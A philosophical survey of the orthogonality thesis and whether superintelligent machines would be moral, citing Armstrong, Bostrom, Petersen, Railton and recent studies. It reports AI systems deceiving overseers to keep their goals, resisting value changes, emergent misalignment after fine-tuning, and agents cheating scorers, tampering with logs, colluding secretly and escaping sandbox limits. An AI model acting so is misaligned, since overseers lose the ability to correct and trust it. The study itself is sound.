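Armstrong first argued that people could also build such machines with roughly human intelligence. The thesis is trivially true of a machine with what Chalmers called a Humean architecture, since a designer can replace its utility function without changing its planner. Armstrong did not rely on such designs, because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not work this way.

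He relied more on the range of human motives. People have been saints, serial killers and firefighters, and crowds used to enjoy public executions. He argued that if anyone has ever had a particular goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with the same goal, most directly by digitally copying that person's brain. Great intelligence does not seem to narrow the range much. He contrasted the humanitarian Darwin with the vindictive Newton, and listed Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, among scientists who did evil.

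A reader objected that some serial killers would rather be without their compulsion to kill, so killing is not really their final goal. Armstrong answered that his argument requires only that some people do have such goals.

These examples are strong evidence against the view that ordinary human intelligence is enough for morality. Kant did not hold that view, and would have regarded Ishii as imperfectly rational. But a copy of Ishii's brain could run much faster than the original, and thousands of copies could work together. Even if Kant was right, the copies might finish their research before they improved morally.

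To go beyond human goals, Armstrong suggested turning means into ends. Someone with a gun to their head may work hard at almost anything the gunman wants, without becoming any less intelligent. Designers could similarly combine an intelligent system with a simple program that checks progress towards G and erases the system if progress stops. The whole machine would then pursue G. This works only if the intelligent system values its survival above everything else. Kant imagined a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person, and thought the man would admit that he could refuse. A machine that was moral in Kant's sense would refuse, so the designers would have to start with one that was not, which should be easy enough at human-level intelligence.

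### Whether superintelligent machines would converge

Armstrong thought his thesis was most vulnerable as applied to superhuman machines, because the process that produces them might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguished two ways this could happen. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all of them would have one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range of present human motives. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but Kantians usually need convergence, because ruling out some harmful goals could still leave others possible.

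Armstrong argued that if intelligent machines converge on the same few goals, they must do so even when their designers try to prevent it. Designers who want some goal will want their machine to keep it, and immoral designers will use every trick they know to stop their machine from caring about morality. For the vast majority of goals, all such attempts would have to fail. He also asked why people who expect designers to fail to give machines the goals they intend expect those machines to end up with the same few goals, since accidents and faulty programming might just as well make the machines' goals more varied.

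A Kantian can answer both points. Suppose a government wanted superintelligent engineers who believed that the earth is flat. Its designers might fail however hard they tried, because any mind good enough to launch satellites would find out the truth. The engineers would all come to hold the same belief, though nobody had intended it. Goals might converge in the same way if there are truths about which ends are worth having, and if knowing those truths changes what a mind pursues. So Armstrong's argument is strong only if goals differ from beliefs in this respect, as Hume thought.

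His argument from Oracles does not depend on this. An Oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the Oracle about the results of different actions and choose the one that best served G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that Oracles are possible.

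Armstrong's argument that an agent with an immoral goal could use an Oracle is probably his best against a Kantian, because the goal and the high intelligence can be in separate parts of the system. The Kantian could reply that the Oracle would itself be moral and would refuse to help, but it would then have to recognise the purpose behind innocent-looking questions about metallurgy as well as refuse the obvious ones. The Kantian could also say that the combination is not one rational agent, but by Chalmers's behavioural standard it would still be superintelligent.

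In a footnote, Armstrong offered a similar idea to those who believe that AIs converge above some level of intelligence. One could link many AIs that are all just below that level and set up the whole group to pursue G. He also suggested that a committee of human-level AIs might supervise a superintelligence and check that it served G, though he admitted that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. In another of his proposals, people might pay a moral AI to pursue G for one day, switch it off, and start again the next day with a fresh copy. A moral AI would presumably refuse if G were the goal of killing everyone.

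### The objection from philosophical ability

In the discussion, a reader objected that a machine might need philosophical ability, the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain point. The reader suggested that this ability might also reliably lead the machine to decide that one particular goal is right, in which case all machines beyond that point would share the goal. This is close to Kant's view that science and ethics draw on the same reason.

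Armstrong agreed that nobody knows enough about philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely, and said he wanted to show only that convergence is very unlikely. The reader thought even that claim was too strong, because the ability to improve one's decision theory through philosophy seems to be correlated with the ability to choose one's goals through it. Humans can do both, whereas today's simple programs do neither. The reader added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

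Someone else replied that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has, but avoiding arbitrary *goals* does not. A paperclip maximiser that worked out a better decision theory would make more paperclips, and one that gave up paperclips as arbitrary would make fewer. Armstrong added that some ways of deciding can be worse than others even if none is best, just as some systems of axioms are contradictory but none is best. He also thought that philosophers have made progress only in how to pursue a given goal, not in which goals to have. Many moral philosophers would dispute that, citing the rejection of slavery as progress. He conceded that the reader's argument was slight evidence for convergence.

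The published paper does not discuss the objection and deliberately leaves out moral realism. Armstrong explained there that philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and cannot settle the matter by experiment, while his own question, which motives people could program into an AI, was mainly empirical. In the discussion he also said that using the term "moral realism" would have put readers on the defensive. He wrote that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. A Kantian thinks it might, if it were smart enough to question its purpose.

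### Possible machines and likely ones

For machines that people could actually build, Armstrong defended only a weaker claim than his thesis, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. He said this was mainly a warning to designers that they have to instil good goals themselves and cannot rely on intelligence to produce them.

Several readers of the draft doubted that the warning would have much effect. One predicted that a typical AI researcher would agree that dangerous machines are possible but say that his own approach would probably lead to a benevolent one. Armstrong answered that the paper was a first step and that practical arguments for researchers would come later. Another reader preferred Goertzel's view that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice, even if any combination is possible in principle. This reader said that the space of all possible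 minds is about as relevant to the AIs people will build as the set of all arrangements of a person's molecules is to the children that person might have.

In a section of the draft that is missing from the published version, Armstrong tried to connect possibility with probability. He argued that as long as nobody knows how people will build superintelligence, they should treat almost any goal as possible. The thesis would "pretty much" collapse shortly before the first AIs arrived, because people would then know which goals to expect. A reader objected that this confuses possibility with probability, and that giving every goal an equal chance would clearly be wrong. Armstrong said he would restructure the section. He had wanted to answer philosophers who say that nobody knows which moral theory is true but that a rational being would find it. He thought that, from a human point of view,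 this is equivalent to saying that the machine's goals could be anything.

That is true of someone with no idea which moral theory is correct, but most people have some idea. They would be surprised if the correct theory recommended torture, so a machine guaranteed to follow it would be less risky than one with an arbitrary goal. To know which kind of machine to expect, people need to know how the methods that produce intelligence also shape goals. Dung has since offered tentative reasons to think the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to present-day machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour.

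## Whether reasoning and training change an agent's final goals

Armstrong left aside the possibility that immoral goals are unstable. Even if people could build a superintelligence with almost any goal, most such machines might end up moral because thinking or learning tends to improve their goals. Chalmers considered this kind of change when he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Bostrom, however, gave a reason to expect agents to keep their final goals.

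### A paperclip maximiser offered a moral goal

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom inferred that agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their final goals, and called this "goal-content integrity". The argument applies only to final goals, not means, so the maximiser will still switch from steel to aluminium whenever that helps. He thought that keeping its goals might matter more to a software agent than surviving, since a program can change bodies or make exact copies of itself. A maximiser might accept deletion if a copy was about to take over its factories, but it would resist an update that left it running with a different goal.

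Suppose a paperclip maximiser's engineers offer it an update that would replace its goal with helping people. It expects to make a million tonnes of paperclips if it refuses, and 1,000 tonnes, all that people can use, if it accepts. It has to decide by its current goal, so it refuses. It may know that the new goal is morally better and that it would be glad of the update afterwards, but neither fact leads to more paperclips. A mother would probably refuse a pill that made her stop loving her children and feel happy about it, for much the same reason.

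A Kantian can accept that the maximiser has an instrumental reason to refuse a change to its final goals and say that it also has better reasons to accept. Predicting that it will refuse requires assuming that only instrumental reasons motivate it. Dung states this assumption explicitly, writing that defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the machine already has. This fairly describes a planner with a fixed utility function, but it is less obviously true of a machine whose goals and beliefs influence each other, which Chalmers thought possible.

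People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, and Dung considers why a machine should be different. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. But hunger strikers refuse food on principle, sometimes until they die. Perhaps they have overruled the drive without revising it, but a maximiser that overruled its drive to make paperclips would be safe enough. Dung also argues that people and machines are very different, and that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. This argument is better, though it depends on how training works.

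### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

An agent that needs others to trust it can make keeping its commitments a final goal, if they can inspect its goals and confirm the change. It may also want to change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. Suppose the engineers will switch the maximiser off unless it accepts the update. If accepting leads to 1,000 tonnes of paperclips and refusing leads to none, it should accept rather than refuse. But it could also pretend to accept. If deceiving the engineers would lead to a million tonnes and getting caught would lead to none, pretending is the better plan whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

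An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. A machine with that goal would welcome the update, but somebody would first have to give it that goal. Finally, an agent may save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it expects to use very rarely. The maximiser has little to delete, but a machine with many humane values might discard its concern for a group of people it did not expect to meet.

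In footnotes, Bostrom added that an agent might have to restate its goal if its basic picture of the world changed. He also noted that some agents might treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a goal that is altruistic towards those other agents, because this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. But the altruism would be directed at agents like itself, and Bostrom noted that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had the new goal.

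In all these cases the agent changes its goal because its existing goals recommend the change, or restates a goal it means to keep. Unlike Chalmers's machine, it never concludes that the goal was a mistake. Bostrom allowed that people seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child in a way she does not yet. He thought this might often be because people do not know precisely what their final goals are, and so want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. A superintelligence equally unsure of its goals would have a reason to think about them.

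### Petersen on working out a complex goal

The philosopher Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argued that a superintelligence with a complex goal would be in this position. He offered the argument as devil's advocate and tried to use only principles that Bostrom accepts. In outline:

1. Designers cannot write out a complex final goal in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.
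2. It can learn a final goal only by seeking coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs.
3. A coherent agent's goals have to fit with those of its future selves.
4. For software, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and a designer.
5. So the machine has to seek coherence with its designers' goals, and eventually with everyone's.
6. Reasoning of that kind is ethical reasoning.

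Even "maximise paperclips" is a complex goal. The designers would have to specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. They would also have to specify whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could use it because the machine had turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Petersen pointed out that a machine that counted only usable paperclips would be much less dangerous.

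Petersen argued that a machine can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard for revising goals. He was answering a problem he called "Hume's dilemma". If a machine revises its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, meeting that standard seems to be its real final goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen replied that people do seem to learn what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money. Perhaps Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal. Petersen concluded that coherence avoids the dilemma because it is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

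He took as his model a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which a machine is uncertain which utility function is right and averages over the candidates:

value of an outcome = Σ P(*U* is the right utility function, given that outcome) × *U*(outcome), summed over every candidate *U*

Suppose the machine is 70% confident that a paperclip has to be usable and 30% confident that the right shape is enough. It can make 40 usable paperclips, or use up the people and the paper as well to make 100 that nobody can use. The usable paperclips are worth 40 on either view. The unusable ones are worth 100 on one view and nothing on the other, or 30 on average, so the machine spares the people. If the odds were reversed, the second plan would be worth 70, so the machine would choose it and the people would die. Petersen admitted that it is a mystery how designers could specify the standard by which the machine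 should set these probabilities.

### From the machine's goals to everyone's

Petersen did not think coherence alone was enough for morality. He cited Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. He therefore added a claim about personal identity.

As Street pointed out, Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays works against himself. Petersen thought such a person was closer to two agents in conflict than to one agent with odd tastes, and concluded that a single agent needs goals that are coherent over time. But a program can split, merge or copy itself, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom had suggested that one could sometimes identify such agents by "teleological threads", the goals that run through a series of programs, rather than by their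 bodies or memories. Petersen extended the thread back to the machine's designers. He argued that the machine directs its successors towards its goals and can see that its designers directed it towards theirs. It will therefore try to understand its goal in a way that continues their purposes, and designers who wanted paperclips did not want to be turned into paperclips themselves.

A designer might want to turn everybody into paperclips. Petersen answered that even she belongs to threads that include other people, so the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and theirs and will have to make the best sense it can of everybody's conflicting goals. Several moral theories describe ethical reasoning in roughly this way.

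The weakest part of the argument is the step backwards from a machine's successors to its designers. A machine has a reason to give its successors its own goal, because they will then achieve more of what it wants. It has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and people who know this still use contraception. A machine that is unsure what "paperclip" means has a good reason to study what its designers had in mind, but it can do this without adopting their goals, just as a translator can study an author's opinions to find out what a word means without coming to share them.

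The lack of a sharp line does not help much either, because some cases are still clear. If shared goals hold a thread together, an exact copy of the maximiser belongs to its thread and a person who wants to live does not. Petersen answers that while the machine is still working out its goal, there is no settled fact about which threads it shares. This may be true for a time, but once the machine settles on a goal, it has Bostrom's reason to protect that goal, and it might settle before it has considered everyone.

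### Simple goals and Petersen's estimate

Petersen accepted that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to write down. Designers might specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each within a narrow tolerance, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. If that was enough to produce a superintelligence, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

Petersen was somewhat inclined to think that it would not be enough, perhaps because a simple reward signal cannot support a real mind, or because a goal becomes complex when an agent has very many ways to pursue it. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, however, a machine without a real mind could still be superintelligent. Petersen also suggested that a machine might have to rethink a simple goal after a scientific revolution, for example if it discovered that its idea of an alloy was mistaken. It would then need to decide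 what counts as a paperclip, but it could choose whatever was physically most similar without asking what people wanted.

Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", because his claims are each plausible but much less likely to all be true. For comparison, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true. He thought his estimate was high enough to affect how much people should spend on AI safety, but he also thought they should still be very careful.

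### Railton on learning about the world and learning ethics

Petersen's machine becomes moral by thinking about its goal, but Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggested that a machine might become moral while learning about the world. He proposed a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically, such as harm and unfairness. This connection would make ethics hard to remove, whereas designers who add ethics to a finished intelligence can also remove it without loss.

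Railton's evidence came mostly from human development. By about nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do. They come to understand that other people have beliefs and motives different from their own, much as foraging animals build mental maps that do not depend on where they are standing. Railton thought that the same general ability to model situations and agents later produces moral judgement, and that children do not simply absorb morality from adults. Three- and four-year-olds question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when someone in authority made them.

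He also polled his students at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys. Typically, about 80% say one should divert a trolley from five workers to a side track where it will kill one, and about 75% say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A common explanation is that people recoil from using physical force, so Railton asked about beckoning to a man across the track so that he steps in front of the trolley. Between 60% and 70% of the students still said no. But 70% to 90% approved of waving five workers off the track even if the wave also lures another man onto it. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for pushing the man, and their answers about beckoning were almost the same. They did not say this about a roommate who waved. Railton concluded that the students were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing, using the same understanding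 of people that they use to predict behaviour. He called the polls only suggestive because they were not controlled experiments.

The polls support a link between moral judgement and general intelligence, but not between intelligence and good conduct, since a confidence trickster also needs to know what makes people trust someone. Railton tried to connect intelligence with good conduct by citing evidence that psychopaths have poor attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He admitted that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well by exploiting others, but he answered that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. Self-driving cars that pool their data will learn faster than cars that withhold it, and no known human society consists mainly of people who cooperate only when it benefits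 them individually.

Railton thought that superintelligent machines should be able to see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines had grown up working with people. But people's value as partners depends on how much they can still contribute, and machines might cooperate very well with one another while treating everyone else as an obstacle.

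### Training a system to pursue almost any reward

Dung replied that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that a machine needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score higher on a reward function that somebody else has chosen, suggests that it does not. Dung argued that people can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, even a trivial one. For example, systems that play video games often become very good at collecting points in ways their designers did not intend, such as going round in circles endlessly, even though no player would think this worth doing.

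A reward that comes too rarely is an exception, because it gives the system almost nothing to learn from. Dung also left open whether just any reward could train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs, which is the question that matters for Railton. Training on a game score can produce a superb player, but playing a game does not require a community of inquirers. Dung was also unsure how far his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways, because their final goals are harder to identify.

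A system may also learn a goal that differs from its reward. If testers reward a machine for being helpful, it may learn to be helpful or only to seem so, and it will score equally well as long as the testers cannot tell the difference. This makes a machine's goals harder for designers to choose, but gives no reason to think that they will be moral. Bostrom's argument is little help to designers, because a machine can hardly protect its goals early in training, and by the time it can, they may already be wrong.

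### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Nobody has trained a system that is fully rational in Kant's sense, so the behaviour of existing systems cannot show whether a fully rational being would act morally. It can show whether systems have behaved better as they have become more capable, but even this evidence is hard to interpret, because companies train their models to behave well while making them more capable.

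In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a language model's conduct broadly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took models that normally behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a limited set of examples of code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the models seem to have learned something from the assistant giving people bad code without a good reason.

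Training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models, one trained on each subject, using 168 questions outside that model's subject. Each model gave 1,344 answers, and the misaligned share was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one. The choice of training examples also makes a large difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another subset of the same size led to 20%.

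At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside such models for a cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they report patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned characters, including a toxic one that has the strongest influence on the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual patterns like these in well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) questions whether the models simply switch to an evil character. It reports that models instructed to play one differ from fine-tuned models in how their behaviour relates to their questionnaire answers.

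These results count against a simple Humean picture of language models. On that picture, a model has a planner and a separate list of goals, so one could teach it to write bad code without changing how it answers questions about anything else. Its values seem to be mixed with what it has learned about people, as Railton might expect. But this mixing can make a model worse as easily as better. Wang and colleagues restored good conduct with only a few hundred harmless examples. That is hardly enough to rebuild a damaged intelligence, so whatever the model had lost was probably not essential to its other abilities. The training changed the models directly, so they did not reason their way to bad conduct.

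### Values in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether larger models have more coherent values. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the value of each outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ²:

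P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The formula fitted the larger models better, and those models also had fewer circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random choices would make a quarter of these sets circular, but fewer than 1% were circular in the largest models.

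Petersen's machine also seeks coherence, but the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues measured did not make the models fair. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. A person who found such a conflict between her principles and choices would probably try to resolve it, and Petersen would expect a superintelligence to do the same.

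The models' values also became more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping training data was the cause, though a Kantian might hope that the models were converging on the moral truth. Encouragingly, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's argument would predict, though they may only have been repeating a dislike of such changes common in human writing. Mazeika and colleagues noted that their results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values. They had asked about preferences and had not observed what a model does when it has a task and the means to cheat at it.

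### Capable agents that misbehave

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 agents joined the attack.

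The agents did much of what Railton thought a community of inquirers should do. They shared what they knew, divided up a hard problem and achieved more together than any of them could have alone. But they directed this cooperation against the people running the test and a company unconnected with it. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious, so such agents were evidently able to think of the objection.

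In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. In the same month, another OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

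Mint also reports a possible reason for Astra's behaviour. OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A more persistent model is better at reaching its goals, but it may also carry on when it should stop and ask for permission. A Kantian can fairly say that persistence is only instrumental rationality, but then the companies' progress gives little reason to expect the kind of rationality that, on Kant's view, would make a machine moral.

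## Whether a fully moral superintelligence would be good for humans

Chalmers presumed that fully moral machines would be benign, but in the same article he called the chances of human survival "at best unclear" under a machine that values human life only as it values all conscious or intelligent life. Many moral philosophers think a moral agent ought to value human life this way. If they are right, a machine could be fully moral and still have what Chalmers called "the wrong value system".

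He had also allowed that replacing humans might be good from an impartial standpoint, though bad for the humans. He was also undecided between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species. Human self-interest favoured enhancement, but he thought morality could favour either.

Whether a moral machine would be benign depends on what morality requires. Kant's own ethics gives people more protection than most theories do. But someone can agree with Kant that reason leads to morality and still think that morality is, for example, utilitarian.

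### A machine that treats people as ends

A Kantian machine would not replace people with something better. Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* that a thing with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, but a rational being has dignity, which has no equivalent. On this view, creating a million happier machines would not make up for killing one person.

The same respect limits what the machine could do for people. Kant thought everyone has a duty to promote other people's happiness, but according to their own idea of it and without deceiving them. If a smoker understood the risks and refused to quit, the machine could offer her treatment but could not secretly drug her coffee. Kant also held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A superintelligence could usually find another way to stop the murderer, so this rule might do less harm than it would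 if people followed it. But Kant left agents some choice about whom to help and how much, so people might be safe from a Kantian machine but get little help from it.

Beings without reason are less safe than rational ones, because Kant called them things and thought they have value only as means. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot ask whether they could will their principles as universal law. Many Kantians have arguments for including them anyway, but the machine would have to accept one of those arguments. Kant objected to cruelty to animals mainly because it dulls the sympathy that people need in dealing with one another, so a machine without sympathy would not have even that reason to avoid it.

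A machine might also protect every living person yet let the species die out. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, compares how different moral views would judge such outcomes. One is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which is related to Kant's view and holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres reports Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's conclusion that, on this view, extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. Hans Jonas, by contrast, thought that humans must preserve the possibility of life like theirs because they are the only creatures known to take moral responsibility for what they do. A moral superintelligence would take responsibility too, so Jonas's reason would no longer apply only to humans.

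### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined a very powerful agent that carries out a moral theory exactly as stated. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told, for example by polishing a dish until it is paper-thin. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set that covers every situation, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it.

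If people chose hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure is good, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Muehlhauser and Helm then considered machines with similar instructions. One that maximised human pleasure might alter people's brains to make them feel intense pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. One that minimised human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. Because people's present desires conflict, one that maximised the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. A rule against harming humans gives no answer when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

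In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm said they expected Kantianism to fail too, but they did not work out a case. One possible case is a genie that enforces a ban on lying, which would presumably stop guests from praising a dinner they disliked.

The genie is dangerous because it is extremely powerful and takes its instructions literally. A fully moral superintelligence would have the same power, but it would do what is actually right rather than apply a faulty formula literally. Muehlhauser and Helm were testing theories that people have already devised, and admitted they could not show that all of these would fail. When a theory recommends killing everyone to prevent suffering, most philosophers count this against the theory. The thought experiment is therefore a good warning against programming a machine with a mistaken theory, but it does not show that true morality would be bad for people.

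Muehlhauser and Helm inferred from people's dislike of a universe of tiny blissful minds that pleasure is not the only thing people value. A hedonist can accept this and answer that people value the wrong things, so the dislike does not show that true morality would be good for humans.

### A galaxy for humans

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the possibility that a fully moral superintelligence would be bad for humans, in a passage that Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) quotes and criticises. Designers might tell a machine to find out what is morally right and do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the machine might carry out this instruction correctly by converting all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", which produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably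 die.

Bostrom was inclined to prefer a universe in which everything except the Milky Way became hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure. A hundred billion galaxies would be producing pleasure, and people and animals could flourish in the remaining one for billions of years. Sparing the Milky Way would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. He thought someone could prefer this while still giving great weight to morality.

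Häggström replied that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant, just as a murderer cannot excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. The preserve might contain 10²⁴ flourishing beings when there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, 10²¹ times as many. He suggested that choosing the preserve would then be far more immoral than anything anyone on earth has ever done. Häggström shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doubted only that choosing it gives great weight to morality.

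A fully moral machine might have less freedom to favour humans than a human programmer would. Most people think that a mother may save her own child before two strangers, and perhaps humans may favour humans in the same way. But the machine is not human, so unless it owes its makers something like gratitude, the machine might be wrong to set aside a galaxy for people, even if people may keep one for themselves.

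Moral uncertainty might protect people better. A machine that was unsure whether hedonism is true would have reason to wait, because it could turn the Milky Way into hedonium later but could not easily bring back the people it had killed. But if it simply multiplied the number of possible beings by the probability of each theory, a little confidence in hedonism might outweigh the interests of everyone alive. A superintelligence might also not stay unsure for long.

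### Replacement and the meaning of "humanity"

Utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare are often among those most worried about human extinction. Torres cites an estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day live in computer simulations, and extinction might prevent all those lives. But if a superintelligence created these people, there would be more than 10⁴⁸ of them for each of the eight billion humans it replaced. This form of utilitarianism can therefore imply that replacing humanity would be hardly any loss, even though it counts extinction as an immense one.

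As Torres points out, some definitions of humanity make this hard to notice. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants as human if they have at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. Under such definitions, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Anyone who promises that a moral superintelligence will be good for humanity should therefore say whether "humanity" includes the superintelligence.

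### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence that fully respects human values and knows more about ethics and human minds than people do. It discovers that people and animals suffer much more than they realise. They overlook this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive. The machine notices that people consider it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that minimising suffering is a higher human value than maximising happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on earth.

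Metzinger did not present this as a prediction or give it a probability. He distinguished anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children, from the view that anyone should kill existing people. He also did not assume moral realism, since he thinks moral sentences are neither true nor false. His machine only tries to make people's values consistent with one another and with the facts. He described a happier alternative in which the machine changes people's brains so that their lives go well, though wild animals would continue to suffer.

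Häggström had described a harsher version in 2014. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true and every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. Total pleasure minus total suffering would then be negative if any sentient beings existed and zero if none did, so a machine that knew this would try to exterminate them all.

Metzinger's machine cannot conclude that non-existence is in the interest of future people just from the premise that suffering is more urgent than happiness. If suffering matters three times as much as pleasure, a life with ten hours of pleasure for every hour of equally intense suffering is still good overall. The conclusion follows only if preventing suffering takes absolute priority or if most lives are much worse than they seem. Metzinger left open which kind of priority the machine would give to suffering, and he admitted that his premise about how much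 people suffer might be false. The conclusion is also odd because people who never exist have no interests.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objected that weighing only happiness and suffering leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. He also doubted that there is a single correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine inferred people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that their wish to live is a bias. If it asked what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, the answer would depend on how it resolved their inconsistencies. The machine could therefore reach Metzinger's conclusion only if its designers' instructions allowed it to. Gloor thought the scenario raised the question of whether people would give such instructions or rule out this outcome in advance.

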